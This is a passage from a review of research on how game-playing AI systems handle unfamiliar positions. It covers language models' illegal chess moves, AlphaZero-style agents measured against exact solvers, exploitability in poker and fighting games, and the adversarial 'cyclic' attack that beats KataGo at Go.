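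| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

(The GPT figures come from moves written as a start square and an end square, and the others from standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues found the same pattern with both.)

Illegal moves are more convincing evidence than weak ones, because a strong move may be harder to find on a strange board. But the random boards also test a different part of the rules. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the well-known positions, and must respond to the threat to the king at once. A model that often overlooks checks would therefore make many illegal moves on the random boards but few in familiar openings.

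Much of the increase in illegal moves in far positions came from positions where the model was in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of far positions where it was in check and in only 1% of the other far positions. For every model, check positions produced more than half of the illegal moves in far positions. Even without check, most models made more illegal moves in far positions than in near ones, but the increase was smaller. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 33% to 52% in one of the comparisons.

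The figure for Claude needs another correction. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 200 of its 500 answers on far boards reached the limit. Leaving those out lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72% to 54%, though the remaining positions may not be typical.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned from self-play and so is much closer to the agents in dispute. With two seconds of search per move, its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position. It made no illegal moves, but its search considers only legal ones, so this isn't evidence of what its network learned. Still, it lost only about half a pawn on its worst kind of position, while the language models collapsed. An agent trained through self-play can, with search, cope with boards that no sensible game would produce.

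This result also shows why it is risky to measure generalisation as a ratio. Leela's worst average was nearly 14 times its best. Pleiss and colleagues report a similar ratio for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which lost about 16 times as much on far boards as on well-known ones, yet few people would say that Leela generalises about as badly. Strong players have high ratios partly because they lose almost nothing in familiar positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's ratio rose to 25, which Pleiss and colleagues see as a widening gap, but in absolute terms reasoning helped it most on the far boards.

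### Have newer models changed the picture?

Newer models play much better, but every model that Pleiss and colleagues tested still did worse on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made the biggest difference, eliminating its illegal moves in near positions and most of them in far ones. Current models may therefore not do as badly as the older ones in the table. Pleiss and colleagues tested the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with extended reasoning switched off.

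Ordinary chess puzzles are a poor guide to how models handle positions that normal play does not produce, because they involve familiar patterns, such as forks and forced checkmates, that chess books and websites discuss extensively. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored at least 80% on most of the 20 types of puzzle.

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 tasks in retrograde chess, a less familiar kind of problem in which the solver works backwards from a position to find out how it could have arisen. The model attempted each task twice and failed to produce the required final answer in 22 of 24 attempts. When it could run code, it failed in 18. In some failed answers, it rejected possible histories or treated a temporary obstruction as permanent.

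Pricope suggests that models do badly on these problems because their training data contain few worked examples of them. This explanation fits the pattern, but the 12 tasks are difficult and the test had no matching set of familiar tasks for comparison. We also can't tell from this test whether GPT-6 Astra would still make illegal moves on a random board.

### Why both chess studies can be right

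One study found that a network follows the rules of chess even in positions far from its training data, while the other found that much larger language models often break them. But the first network was trained only on chess. Its half a billion training examples covered an enormous variety of boards, and the answer to each was a legal move. Chess makes up only a small part of a language model's training text, and much of that part is about well-known openings.

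Experiments with a smaller network suggest that the training positions matter a lot. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained versions of a 25-million-parameter network on different sets of chess positions and tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time and found a correct move 82% of the time. For a version trained on 54,681 positions from engine games, the rates were 28% for legal moves and 2% for correct ones. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of positions in training, but the first version was also trained on 244 times as many, so either the kind or the number of positions could be responsible.

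The two studies also tested different parts of the rules. The random boards in the language-model study often put the player to move in check. On the boards full of knights and rooks, Black has only a king, so White can never be in check, and the transformer's 90% does not measure how it would handle check. Its mistakes with pinned pieces in the unusual puzzles were also failures to protect the king. We would need to run the transformer on the random boards to know how much better it is.

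The studies largely agree that strategy gets worse in unfamiliar positions. The transformer's choices matched Stockfish's less often on most of the unusual boards, and it scored much lower in Chess960 and Horde. The language models' legal moves also became worse as the positions became less familiar.

### Human concepts in Chess960

Another way to test understanding is to look inside the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier transformer of the same size, which played standard chess at grandmaster level but was closer to an amateur in Chess960. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal activity, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled.

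With the most accurate of three methods, detection of knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 84% in standard chess to 72% in Chess960, and detection of control of the centre fell from 77% to 73%. Lomasov and colleagues describe drops of 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their table shows drops of 4 to 11 percentage points for this method.

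The conclusion is stronger than this evidence allows. Classifiers trained only on Chess960 positions did no better on most of the concepts, so those positions may be harder to classify, or 40 examples of each concept may be too few. A classifier also shows only that the network contains information about a concept, which the network may not use to choose a move. The fall in playing strength is better evidence of limited adaptation.

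### Superhuman play and perfect play

A program can beat every human and still play badly in some positions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) define superhuman play as getting better results than humans or other strong opponents, and perfect play as choosing a best move from every legal state. To measure the gap between the two, they trained agents on two games that have exact solvers.

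The agents used the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead through possible moves, using the network to choose which to explore.

One of the games was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to get four in a row. The other was Chomp, which starts with a full rectangle of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

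The Chomp solver gives each position $s$ a Grundy number:

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move away from } s\},$$

where mex means the smallest whole number from zero upwards that is missing from the set. If only the poisoned square remains, the player to move has already lost, and the Grundy number is 0. With two squares in a row, the player can move to that position, so the set is $\{0\}$ and the Grundy number is 1. The player to move can force a win whenever the number isn't 0, and a winning move is any that leaves the opponent at 0.

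In 60 games of Connect Four against themselves, the standard agents chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. In positions reached by random legal moves, they chose a best move in only 33 of 56, or 59%.

In Chomp, the results depended on the shape of the board. In the example games on square boards that Kong and colleagues examined, the agent made the correct move whenever it had a winning position. Square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. On 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards, where that method isn't available, the agents' first move was wrong in all 60 games on each board.

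Self-play can fail to correct a network's mistakes about how good a position is, because both sides share the same weaknesses. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver counted as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. Training on these results pushes the network to rate lost positions as good.

Kong and colleagues also trained agents with extra guidance from the solver. In all 60 full games on the 10-by-11 board, these agents chose a winning move whenever they had one. In positions that came from random moves, they did so in only 29 of 35 cases. We'd expect this gap if training had concentrated on states that good play reaches. By contrast, on the 9-by-10 board, the agents made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games and in none of 34 random positions. The samples are small, but the six mistakes on the 10-by-11 board show that the agents there weren't perfect in every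 state.

Kong and colleagues judged their agents against solvers, not human opponents, so the experiment doesn't establish that these agents were superhuman. It does show that full games can be a misleading test of how well an agent plays every position. No human plays chess or Go perfectly either, so missing the best move isn't in itself evidence of memorisation, but a mistake that a weak player would immediately recognise is more worrying.

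### Two extra stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes like that in Go programs, including KataGo, one of the strongest. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where the stones made no real difference. They checked this by running KataGo with a much longer search and requiring its estimate of the winning chances to stay almost the same. They then searched for an altered position in which the program under test chose a move that lost the game.

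Lan and colleagues found losing moves by KataGo in fewer games when it searched more. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions a Go program examines before it plays. They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself. They found a losing move in every game when KataGo used 25 visits or fewer, and in 13 games when it used 50.

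In these figures, a game counts as a success for the attack if KataGo failed in even one altered position. Each game had about 600,000 such positions on average, so the figures do not mean that KataGo fails in most of them. At 50 visits, the search for a losing move required trying nearly 90,000 positions per game on average.

Many of the mistakes were nevertheless obvious. Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. When given the original best move as a hint, the amateurs could recognise all the mistakes that programs made without search and 70% of those made with search.

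One cause was that the networks gave too much weight to the most recent moves. Their input includes the order in which players placed the stones, and the added stones came last. Without search, the attack with a single stone succeeded in 84% of games, and in 58% when Lan and colleagues averaged the network's choices over two different orders.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo using only ordinary moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they called the altered positions unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo itself had just wasted a turn. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could simply make it resign.

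Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into these positions during a real game. That is a good objection to treating the result as a way to beat KataGo. It matters less to the question of whether KataGo can find a good move in any legal position, since a person taking over the game at that point could see what to do.

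## How an exploit differs from unfamiliar play

A Go player can use legal moves to steer a program into positions it plays badly. People often call the resulting loss an exploit, whether the opponent found a lasting weakness or tried something odd and got lucky. Game theory can measure how much an agent could lose to the best possible opponent, but this measure doesn't explain why the agent loses.

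### Best response and exploitability

Suppose two players play a game in which whatever one wins, the other loses, and one of them is an agent with an unchanging policy $\pi$. The other player's best response is the strategy that scores highest on average against $\pi$. Let $u(\tau,\pi)$ be the average winnings of an opponent who plays strategy $\tau$ against the agent. Let $v$ be the value of the game to that opponent, which is what they would win on average if both sides played perfectly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define exploitability as

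$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau,\pi) - v,$$

the amount that a best response wins beyond the value of the game. An agent with an exploitability of zero plays an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees it at least its own share of the value against anyone.

Take an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is zero. If a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 1, an opponent can expect the following per game:

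- always rock: $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$;
- always paper: $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$;
- always scissors: $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$.

Mixing the three moves can't do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response and the agent's exploitability is 0.3. Always playing paper would lose every round to another opponent who noticed it and played scissors, so its own exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

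In a game that ends in a win or a loss, with the players taking turns to go first, the value is a win rate of 50%, so an opponent that wins 90% of the time gains 40 percentage points beyond it. Some work, such as *Reinforcement Learning*, instead reports the opponent's win rate itself as the exploitability.

### Four ways to lose

An opponent may win simply by playing better, as Rerun probably did against OpenAI Five. Exploitability includes the gain from stronger play, since the best response to a weak chess player may just be excellent chess.

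An opponent may also win with a surprise that works only once. Perhaps the agent made an unlucky random choice, or the surprise depended on cards or a map that won't come up again. The organisers may also replace the agent, as DeepMind did after each of AlphaStar's games against TLO and MaNa.

An exploit keeps working because it targets a specific weakness. For example, some attackers win nearly every game against KataGo even though they play Go badly.

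Finally, an opponent may benefit from a fault in the game's rules or software. In competitions for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, programs have 200 milliseconds for each move after the first. An opponent that could make a program run out of time could win without outplaying it. Such faults aren't always easy to distinguish from exploits. For example, one attack on KataGo gets the program to end the game early under a scoring rule that people don't normally use. But KataGo had trained under that rule, so the mistake was in its play.

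We would expect these defeats to look different under four tests:

| How the agent loses | Does the strategy keep winning against the frozen agent? | Does it lose to ordinary players? | Does the agent badly misjudge its position? | Does training on examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger play | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Partly, if the agent learns to play better |
| One-off surprise | No | Possibly | Possibly, in that game | There may be nothing to correct |
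| Repeatable exploit | Yes | Often | Often | It may stop one version |
| Fault in rules or software | Yes, until someone fixes it | Possibly | Possibly | Not if the fault lies outside the policy |

### Does it keep winning, and against whom?

Even a large advantage can take many games to detect. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who always chooses paper will be ahead after ten games about 84% of the time. A player who chooses evenly at random has no advantage but will still be ahead about 42% of the time. After 100 games, the paper player will almost certainly be ahead. Single wins in OpenAI's Arena were therefore weak evidence that a strategy had an advantage.

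If an attacker wins repeatedly, its success isn't a lucky surprise, but it may still be the stronger player. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues look for a non-transitive result, in which the agent beats some other player who in turn beats the attacker. They also track how much computing power the attacker uses, because anyone could beat an agent by training a similar one for longer. They would hesitate to call a win by a stronger player an attack, even if that player took much less computing power to train.

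Elo ratings let us put a number on this. If one player's rating is $d$ points below another's, Elo predicts that the lower-rated player will score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

of the points on average. A player rated 400 points below an agent should score about 9%. If that player keeps scoring 70% with one strategy, while the ratings still describe their results against everyone else, the strategy is probably an exploit.

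A strong player can also use an exploit, so beating ordinary players doesn't show that a strategy is good in general. The Arena team with ten wins may have been excellent at Dota 2 and also have found a weakness peculiar to OpenAI Five. Checking this would require trying the same plan against human teams that OpenAI Five usually beats. If the plan worked much less well against them, the agent probably had such a weakness.

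Researchers can also reward exploits without meaning to. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had language models write and improve game-playing programs. They warn that testing new programs against an unchanging opponent may favour programs that exploit that opponent's particular flaws. They therefore make the best program the next opponent once the others have stopped improving.

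### Does the agent know it is in trouble?

Many agents estimate their chances as they play, so we can compare the estimates with the results. Witty and colleagues used this comparison, the value-estimate condition, for altered boards. The rock-paper-scissors agent fails the condition if it estimates that it will break even against the paper player, because it loses 0.3 per game.

When KataGo loses to one of these attacks, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive capture. When an agent gradually loses to a better player, its estimate is more likely to fall over many moves. A sudden collapse after a long period of near-certainty suggests that the agent was evaluating some aspect of the position incorrectly all along.

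This is only supporting evidence. In a game with hidden cards, an agent can be right to think it is winning and still lose to an unlikely card, so its estimates count as evidence only if they are wrong on average over many games. An agent can also judge a position correctly but not find the right move. And agents trained by self-play learn to predict results against players like themselves, so they may be too optimistic even when a much stronger opponent beats them fairly.

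### Does practice remove the weakness?

If an agent fails only because it has never met a strategy, a modest number of examples may be enough to fix the problem. The 2017 Dota bot had never faced Pajkatt's early magic wand, so OpenAI added his items to its training. But checking that the original strategy no longer works isn't enough to confirm the fix.

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agent trains against opponents who always play paper and shifts to 0.2 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.5 scissors. Always playing paper now loses 0.3 per game, but an opponent who switches to rock gains $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ per game. The agent now beats the opponents it trained against, but its exploitability has fallen by only a third, from 0.3 to 0.2.

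Similarly, training KataGo on examples of the attack stopped the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat it again using a variation of the same idea. Testing a repair therefore requires training a new opponent against the repaired agent.

### If it always works, isn't it an exploit?

Freezing an agent seems to remove the distinction between an exploit and unfamiliar play. A frozen agent doesn't learn from its losses, so an unusual opening that confuses it once will probably keep confusing it. Any unfamiliar play that works reliably is a strategy with a positive gain against that agent, and the formula for exploitability counts it in full. Even if the agent lost only because it had never seen the strategy before, the strategy would still be an exploit.

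Judged by the score alone, unfamiliar play that reliably beats an agent is an exploit by the game-theoretic definition. Randomness and hidden information only change how often the strategy works. The main exception is an agent with a record of earlier games, because its behaviour can change as the record grows, even if its policy stays the same. Such an agent could lose to a strategy once and then respond differently.

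The remaining differences are the cause and the remedy. Two agents could both play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, giving each an exploitability of 0.3. The first plays too much rock because its training opponents rarely played paper. The second has learned to play all three equally, but a fault in the code that turns its probabilities into moves makes rock come up too often. More varied opponents would probably help the first agent, while the second needs its code fixed. OpenAI Five's scripted item purchases were a bit like the second case.

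Even when the fault is in the learned policy, lack of experience may not be the cause. AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes although its league had produced them. The remedy there might be to keep old strategies in training, or to vary how opponents carry them out, rather than to search for new strategies.

Giving an agent examples of one early attack can also help show whether it memorises. If it then handles other early attacks better, it has learned something more general. If it handles only close copies of the examples, that supports the claim of local memorisation. The size of the original loss can't distinguish between these cases.

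Two strategies can be equally exploitable even if one's weakness is harder to find. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues compared two strategies for Leduc poker, a small six-card game. One folded every hand, while the other was a rough attempt at equilibrium play. Their exploitability was almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but an opponent learning by trial and error took longer to learn to beat the second. Brockman's claim that nobody had found an easy exploit against OpenAI Five was about how hard a weakness is to find, so it could be true even if OpenAI Five was highly exploitable.

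### Measuring exploitability exactly

In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response. *NashPG* (2025), which describes a method for training agents towards equilibrium play, does this for Leduc and for Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. List every situation that a player can tell apart from the others, based on their own card, any shared card and the betting so far.
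2. Record the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action in each of its situations.
3. Work backwards from the end of the game, choosing the opponent's best action in each of the opponent's situations.
4. Compare the opponent's average winnings with the value of the game.

The opponent can't see the agent's card, so it must choose the same action whichever card the agent holds. The calculation weights each possible card by how likely the agent would be to reach this point holding it.

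Leduc has 936 distinct situations, so this is easy. Researchers have also managed it for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Without fixed bet sizes, the game has about $10^{160}$, which is far too many to go through, and Go has even more.

### Training an opponent instead

For large games, researchers usually freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. The opponent can treat the frozen agent as part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Training may not find the best response, so the amount the opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and a better opponent might win more.

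Timbers and colleagues built an opponent that combines a trained network with search. It can look up what the frozen agent would do in any position, and it uses this to work out which hidden cards the agent is likely to hold. In small games where the exact exploitability is known, it found between 95% and 99.9% of the exploitability of approximate equilibrium strategies.

In larger games, the measured size of an exploit depends heavily on the method used to find it. In fixed-bet Texas hold'em, winnings are usually measured in big blinds, a type of forced bet. A player who acts at random loses 8.8 big blinds per hand to the strongest possible opponent, adding the losses in both seats. Timbers and colleagues' opponent won 7.96 by the same measure, while local best response, an older method for poker, won only 5.69.

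The ranking reversed for Slumbot, a strong program for poker without fixed bet sizes. Timbers and colleagues' opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The older method had won 522 or 763 with the bet sizes its users first allowed, but it won 4,020 when they stopped it from raising until the third betting round. Timbers and colleagues played a reconstruction of the earlier Slumbot, so the programs may not have been identical. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have underestimated Slumbot's weakness severalfold.

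*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with thousands of agents, deals with this by training three opponents with different methods and keeping the best result. That tightens the bound, but a fourth method might still do better.

Measurements taken during training have a similar problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against later versions. The agent probably became harder to exploit, but the opponents used small networks and may have been unable to find the later versions' weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspected the same of AlphaStar's exploiters. The Liar's Poker game also had three players, and exploitability doesn't have the simple meaning there that it has in two-player games.

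### A lower bound can mislead

Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against two Go agents modelled on AlphaZero, which differed in how they learned to estimate their chances of winning. The first agent was weaker, winning 23% of its games against the second. But the trained opponents won about 20% of their games against the first agent and 40% against the second, so the researchers concluded that the weaker agent was less exploitable.

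Those figures show that the weaker agent was harder for this training method to beat, but not that it was less exploitable. A copy of either agent would win half its games against the original, so an opponent that wins 20% or 40% does worse than a copy would. The stronger agent does better than a copy against the weaker one, winning about 77% of their games.

The estimates also rose sharply when Timbers and colleagues trained the opponent in stages, first against an agent that searched very little and then against versions that searched more, up to 800 visits per move. They report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published results as 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. On either reading, the opponent found a weakness that the earlier training had missed in the same type of agent.

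If a trained opponent wins most of its games against an agent, that is strong evidence that the agent has a weakness. Failure to train such an opponent is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Even matches with unequal weaknesses

Two agents can play about equally well against each other but perform very differently against an opponent trained to beat them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) gives an example from Legends of Code and Magic, a game in which players build decks and then fight with cards their opponent can't see.

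ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition, chooses moves with its network alone, without search. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up and added search. Before each turn, Rubin's agent generates many hands and decks its opponent might have, simulates the opponent's reply to each of its plans, and picks the plan with the best average result. In one version of the test, it won 50.5% of games against ByteRL.

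Rubin then trained separate opponents against frozen versions of both agents. These are their average win rates at the end of training:

| Frozen agent | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Rubin's agent, 16 imagined hands and decks | 61.9% |
| Rubin's agent, 64 imagined hands and decks | 69.3% |

The gap between ByteRL and the first search agent is 28 percentage points. The opponent trained against ByteRL reached 90% within 50 rounds of training, while the opponents trained against the two search agents did not reach 90% in 250 rounds.

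The comparison is uneven, though, because the search agents knew their opponent's deck list when they faced the trained opponents, but not in the match that ended 50.5%. With that knowledge, Rubin's agent won 59.6% of its games against ByteRL, so some of its greater resistance may come from the extra information. Rubin also ran each attack only once, which may be why the agent that considered more possibilities did worse. The version Rubin tested over 10,000 games against ByteRL searched much more than either of these agents, and nobody has measured its exploitability.

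Even so, search seems to have helped, because the nine-point advantage from knowing the deck is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap. We don't know how the trained opponents would do against ordinary players, so we can't say how much of their success came from exploiting peculiar weaknesses and how much from generally better play.

### Fighting games and low kicks

The league-trained agent that a new opponent learned to beat in *Reinforcement Learning* played the fighting game Street Fighter II. The researchers ran the same test on the highest-rated agents from four other training methods. All the agents controlled the same character, from the left or right side of the screen:

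| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Trained opponent's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn at once | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Both learn at once, one more slowly | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Even mixture of past opponents | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Best mixture of past opponents | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League with exploiters | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

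On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points higher than the agent trained by the simplest method, which under Elo implies an expected score of about 97% against it. Yet opponents trained to beat these two agents won 94% and 96% of the time, a difference well within the variation between runs. League training mostly improved the agent's results against other agents, rather than its ability to withstand an opponent trained against it.

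The researchers themselves also tried to beat the agents. The agents could defend sensibly when attacked, but a player who stayed defensive and used well-timed low kicks beat them "rather consistently". A person could find, describe and repeat this tactic, so it was much easier to use than the Arena team's plan against OpenAI Five.

However, these agents were not superhuman, and most were rated below the game's built-in opponent, which had ratings of 1,395 and 1,541. The low kicks may have worked partly because the agents were poor players in general. The researchers also don't report how many games were played. To call this an exploit in the narrower sense, we'd want to see the tactic fail against people the agents normally beat.

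### Agents that exploit unfamiliar opponents

Some agents try to profit from the habits of an opponent they have never met. An equilibrium strategy can't do this well. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often averages zero against any opponent, even one who plays too much rock. Switching to paper earns more against that opponent, but a clever one can then switch to scissors.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that reads a record of all its previous hands against the same opponent. Its policy stays frozen during a match, but it can still adapt because the record keeps growing. The agent trained against strong agents, its own past versions and simple hand-written players with obvious habits, such as raising nearly every time.

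In Leduc, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the hand-written players from training and 1.16 against 12 new ones. Without the record of earlier hands, it won about half as much from either group, so it was using what it had seen of unfamiliar opponents. But many of the new players were variations on familiar types, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the player that nearly always raises, and none of the new players in Leduc adapted to the agent.

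In Kuhn poker, the agent's average winnings fell from 0.38 against training opponents to 0.10 against new ones. The new group included players at or near equilibrium, who leave little or nothing to exploit, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a failure to generalise.

In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) avoid some of this problem by comparing their agent with equilibrium play on the same deals. Against 12 held-out opponents in Leduc, the agent earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. About two thirds of the total gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average gain is about 0.04. The agent had evidently learned to recognise some habits better than it had learned to respond to them. Against an opponent who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, perhaps because it kept bluffing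 someone who rarely folded.

Both studies also test whether their agents remain safe by playing them against an equilibrium strategy. Murgoci and colleagues' agent nearly broke even in Leduc, and Caen and colleagues' agent did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. But an agent can lose little against equilibrium play and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always choosing paper breaks even on average against someone who plays all three moves equally often, but loses every game to someone who always plays scissors.

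Li and Huang check safety more directly. Their agent plans as if its opponent will follow the detected habits only part of the time and play freely otherwise. Before using a new strategy in Leduc or another small game, it calculates the exact best response to that strategy and rejects the strategy if the possible loss exceeds a set limit. Against one opponent, a hedged strategy captured 46% of the available gain with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. With the same information about its opponents, an agent that switched at random between equilibrium play and a best response was much more exploitable, at 2.04 chips per hand in Leduc compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's agent.

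## Go programs beaten by players weaker than amateurs

The clearest repeatable exploit of a superhuman agent comes from Go. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that loses to beginners but wins nearly every game against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. Players can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, counting both stones and the empty areas they surround. Go players call stones dead if they are still on the board but can't avoid capture.

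David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learned through self-play and combines a network with search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding roughly one position per visit. On KataGo's turns in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the network's average estimate of KataGo's chances over the positions explored after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gives to $c$. $S$ is the number of positions explored so far from the current position, $S(c)$ is the number explored from $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has explored little.

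If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the search may not correct the mistake unless it follows some line of play as far as the capture.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 search visits per move it plays better than any human.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

The attacker learned by playing against frozen versions of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on the position, but Wang and colleagues gave it no access to the network's weights.

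The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random values. It would have lost every game to a strong KataGo at first, so Wang and colleagues began its training against an early version. They moved it to a later version each time it won more than half its games. For their second attack, they then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### Winning by passing

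The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker takes one corner of the board and scatters a few stones through the rest, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends.

The attacker wins because of how the game is scored. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The attacker's corner counts, but its stray stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily.

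Some people therefore suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or been set up, to play as a human would. Wang and colleagues reject this because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other set.

That answers the objection that the test was unfair. KataGo also badly misjudged its chance of winning. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, yet after its last move it always put that chance above 99.5%. But the critics are right that the attack exposes a mistake about when to stop playing and reveals little about how well KataGo surrounds territory or fights for groups. The attack also stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

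A simple patch also stopped the attacker. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs, where the patched KataGo had to play and lose its stones.

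### The cyclic attack

The first version of the paper reported only the passing attack. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and this one won by capturing stones, so the dispute over scoring doesn't apply. The attack usually goes like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's own stones join up into a closed loop.
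3. The attacker slowly surrounds the loop from outside, often over more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, KataGo builds a huge lead elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the loop's last liberties and captures all of it, which wins the game.

A Go expert on the team analysed one game in which KataGo could have saved its loop of stones at any time before move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have seen how. In attacks of this kind, KataGo can usually save the loop simply by capturing the small group inside it first.

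More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games at every level tested:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, far more than the passing attack needed. A version with about half that training won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

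Wang and colleagues also tested how much search helps in ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

But the fully trained attacker set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

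### What goes wrong in the network

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games. Wu has suggested that this happens because of how the network judges whether a group is safe. It may pass information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. If the stones form a loop, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. It would then rate the loop as very safe even if few liberties were left.

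Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in the network's internal activity. They made pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, enough to close or break the loop. The change made almost no difference to the score, the best moves or which groups could escape, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The clearest internal difference was in layer 26 of about 40, where a few channels (grids with one number for each point) changed across the whole board. As a check, a stone was moved on a board where the loop was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on loops.

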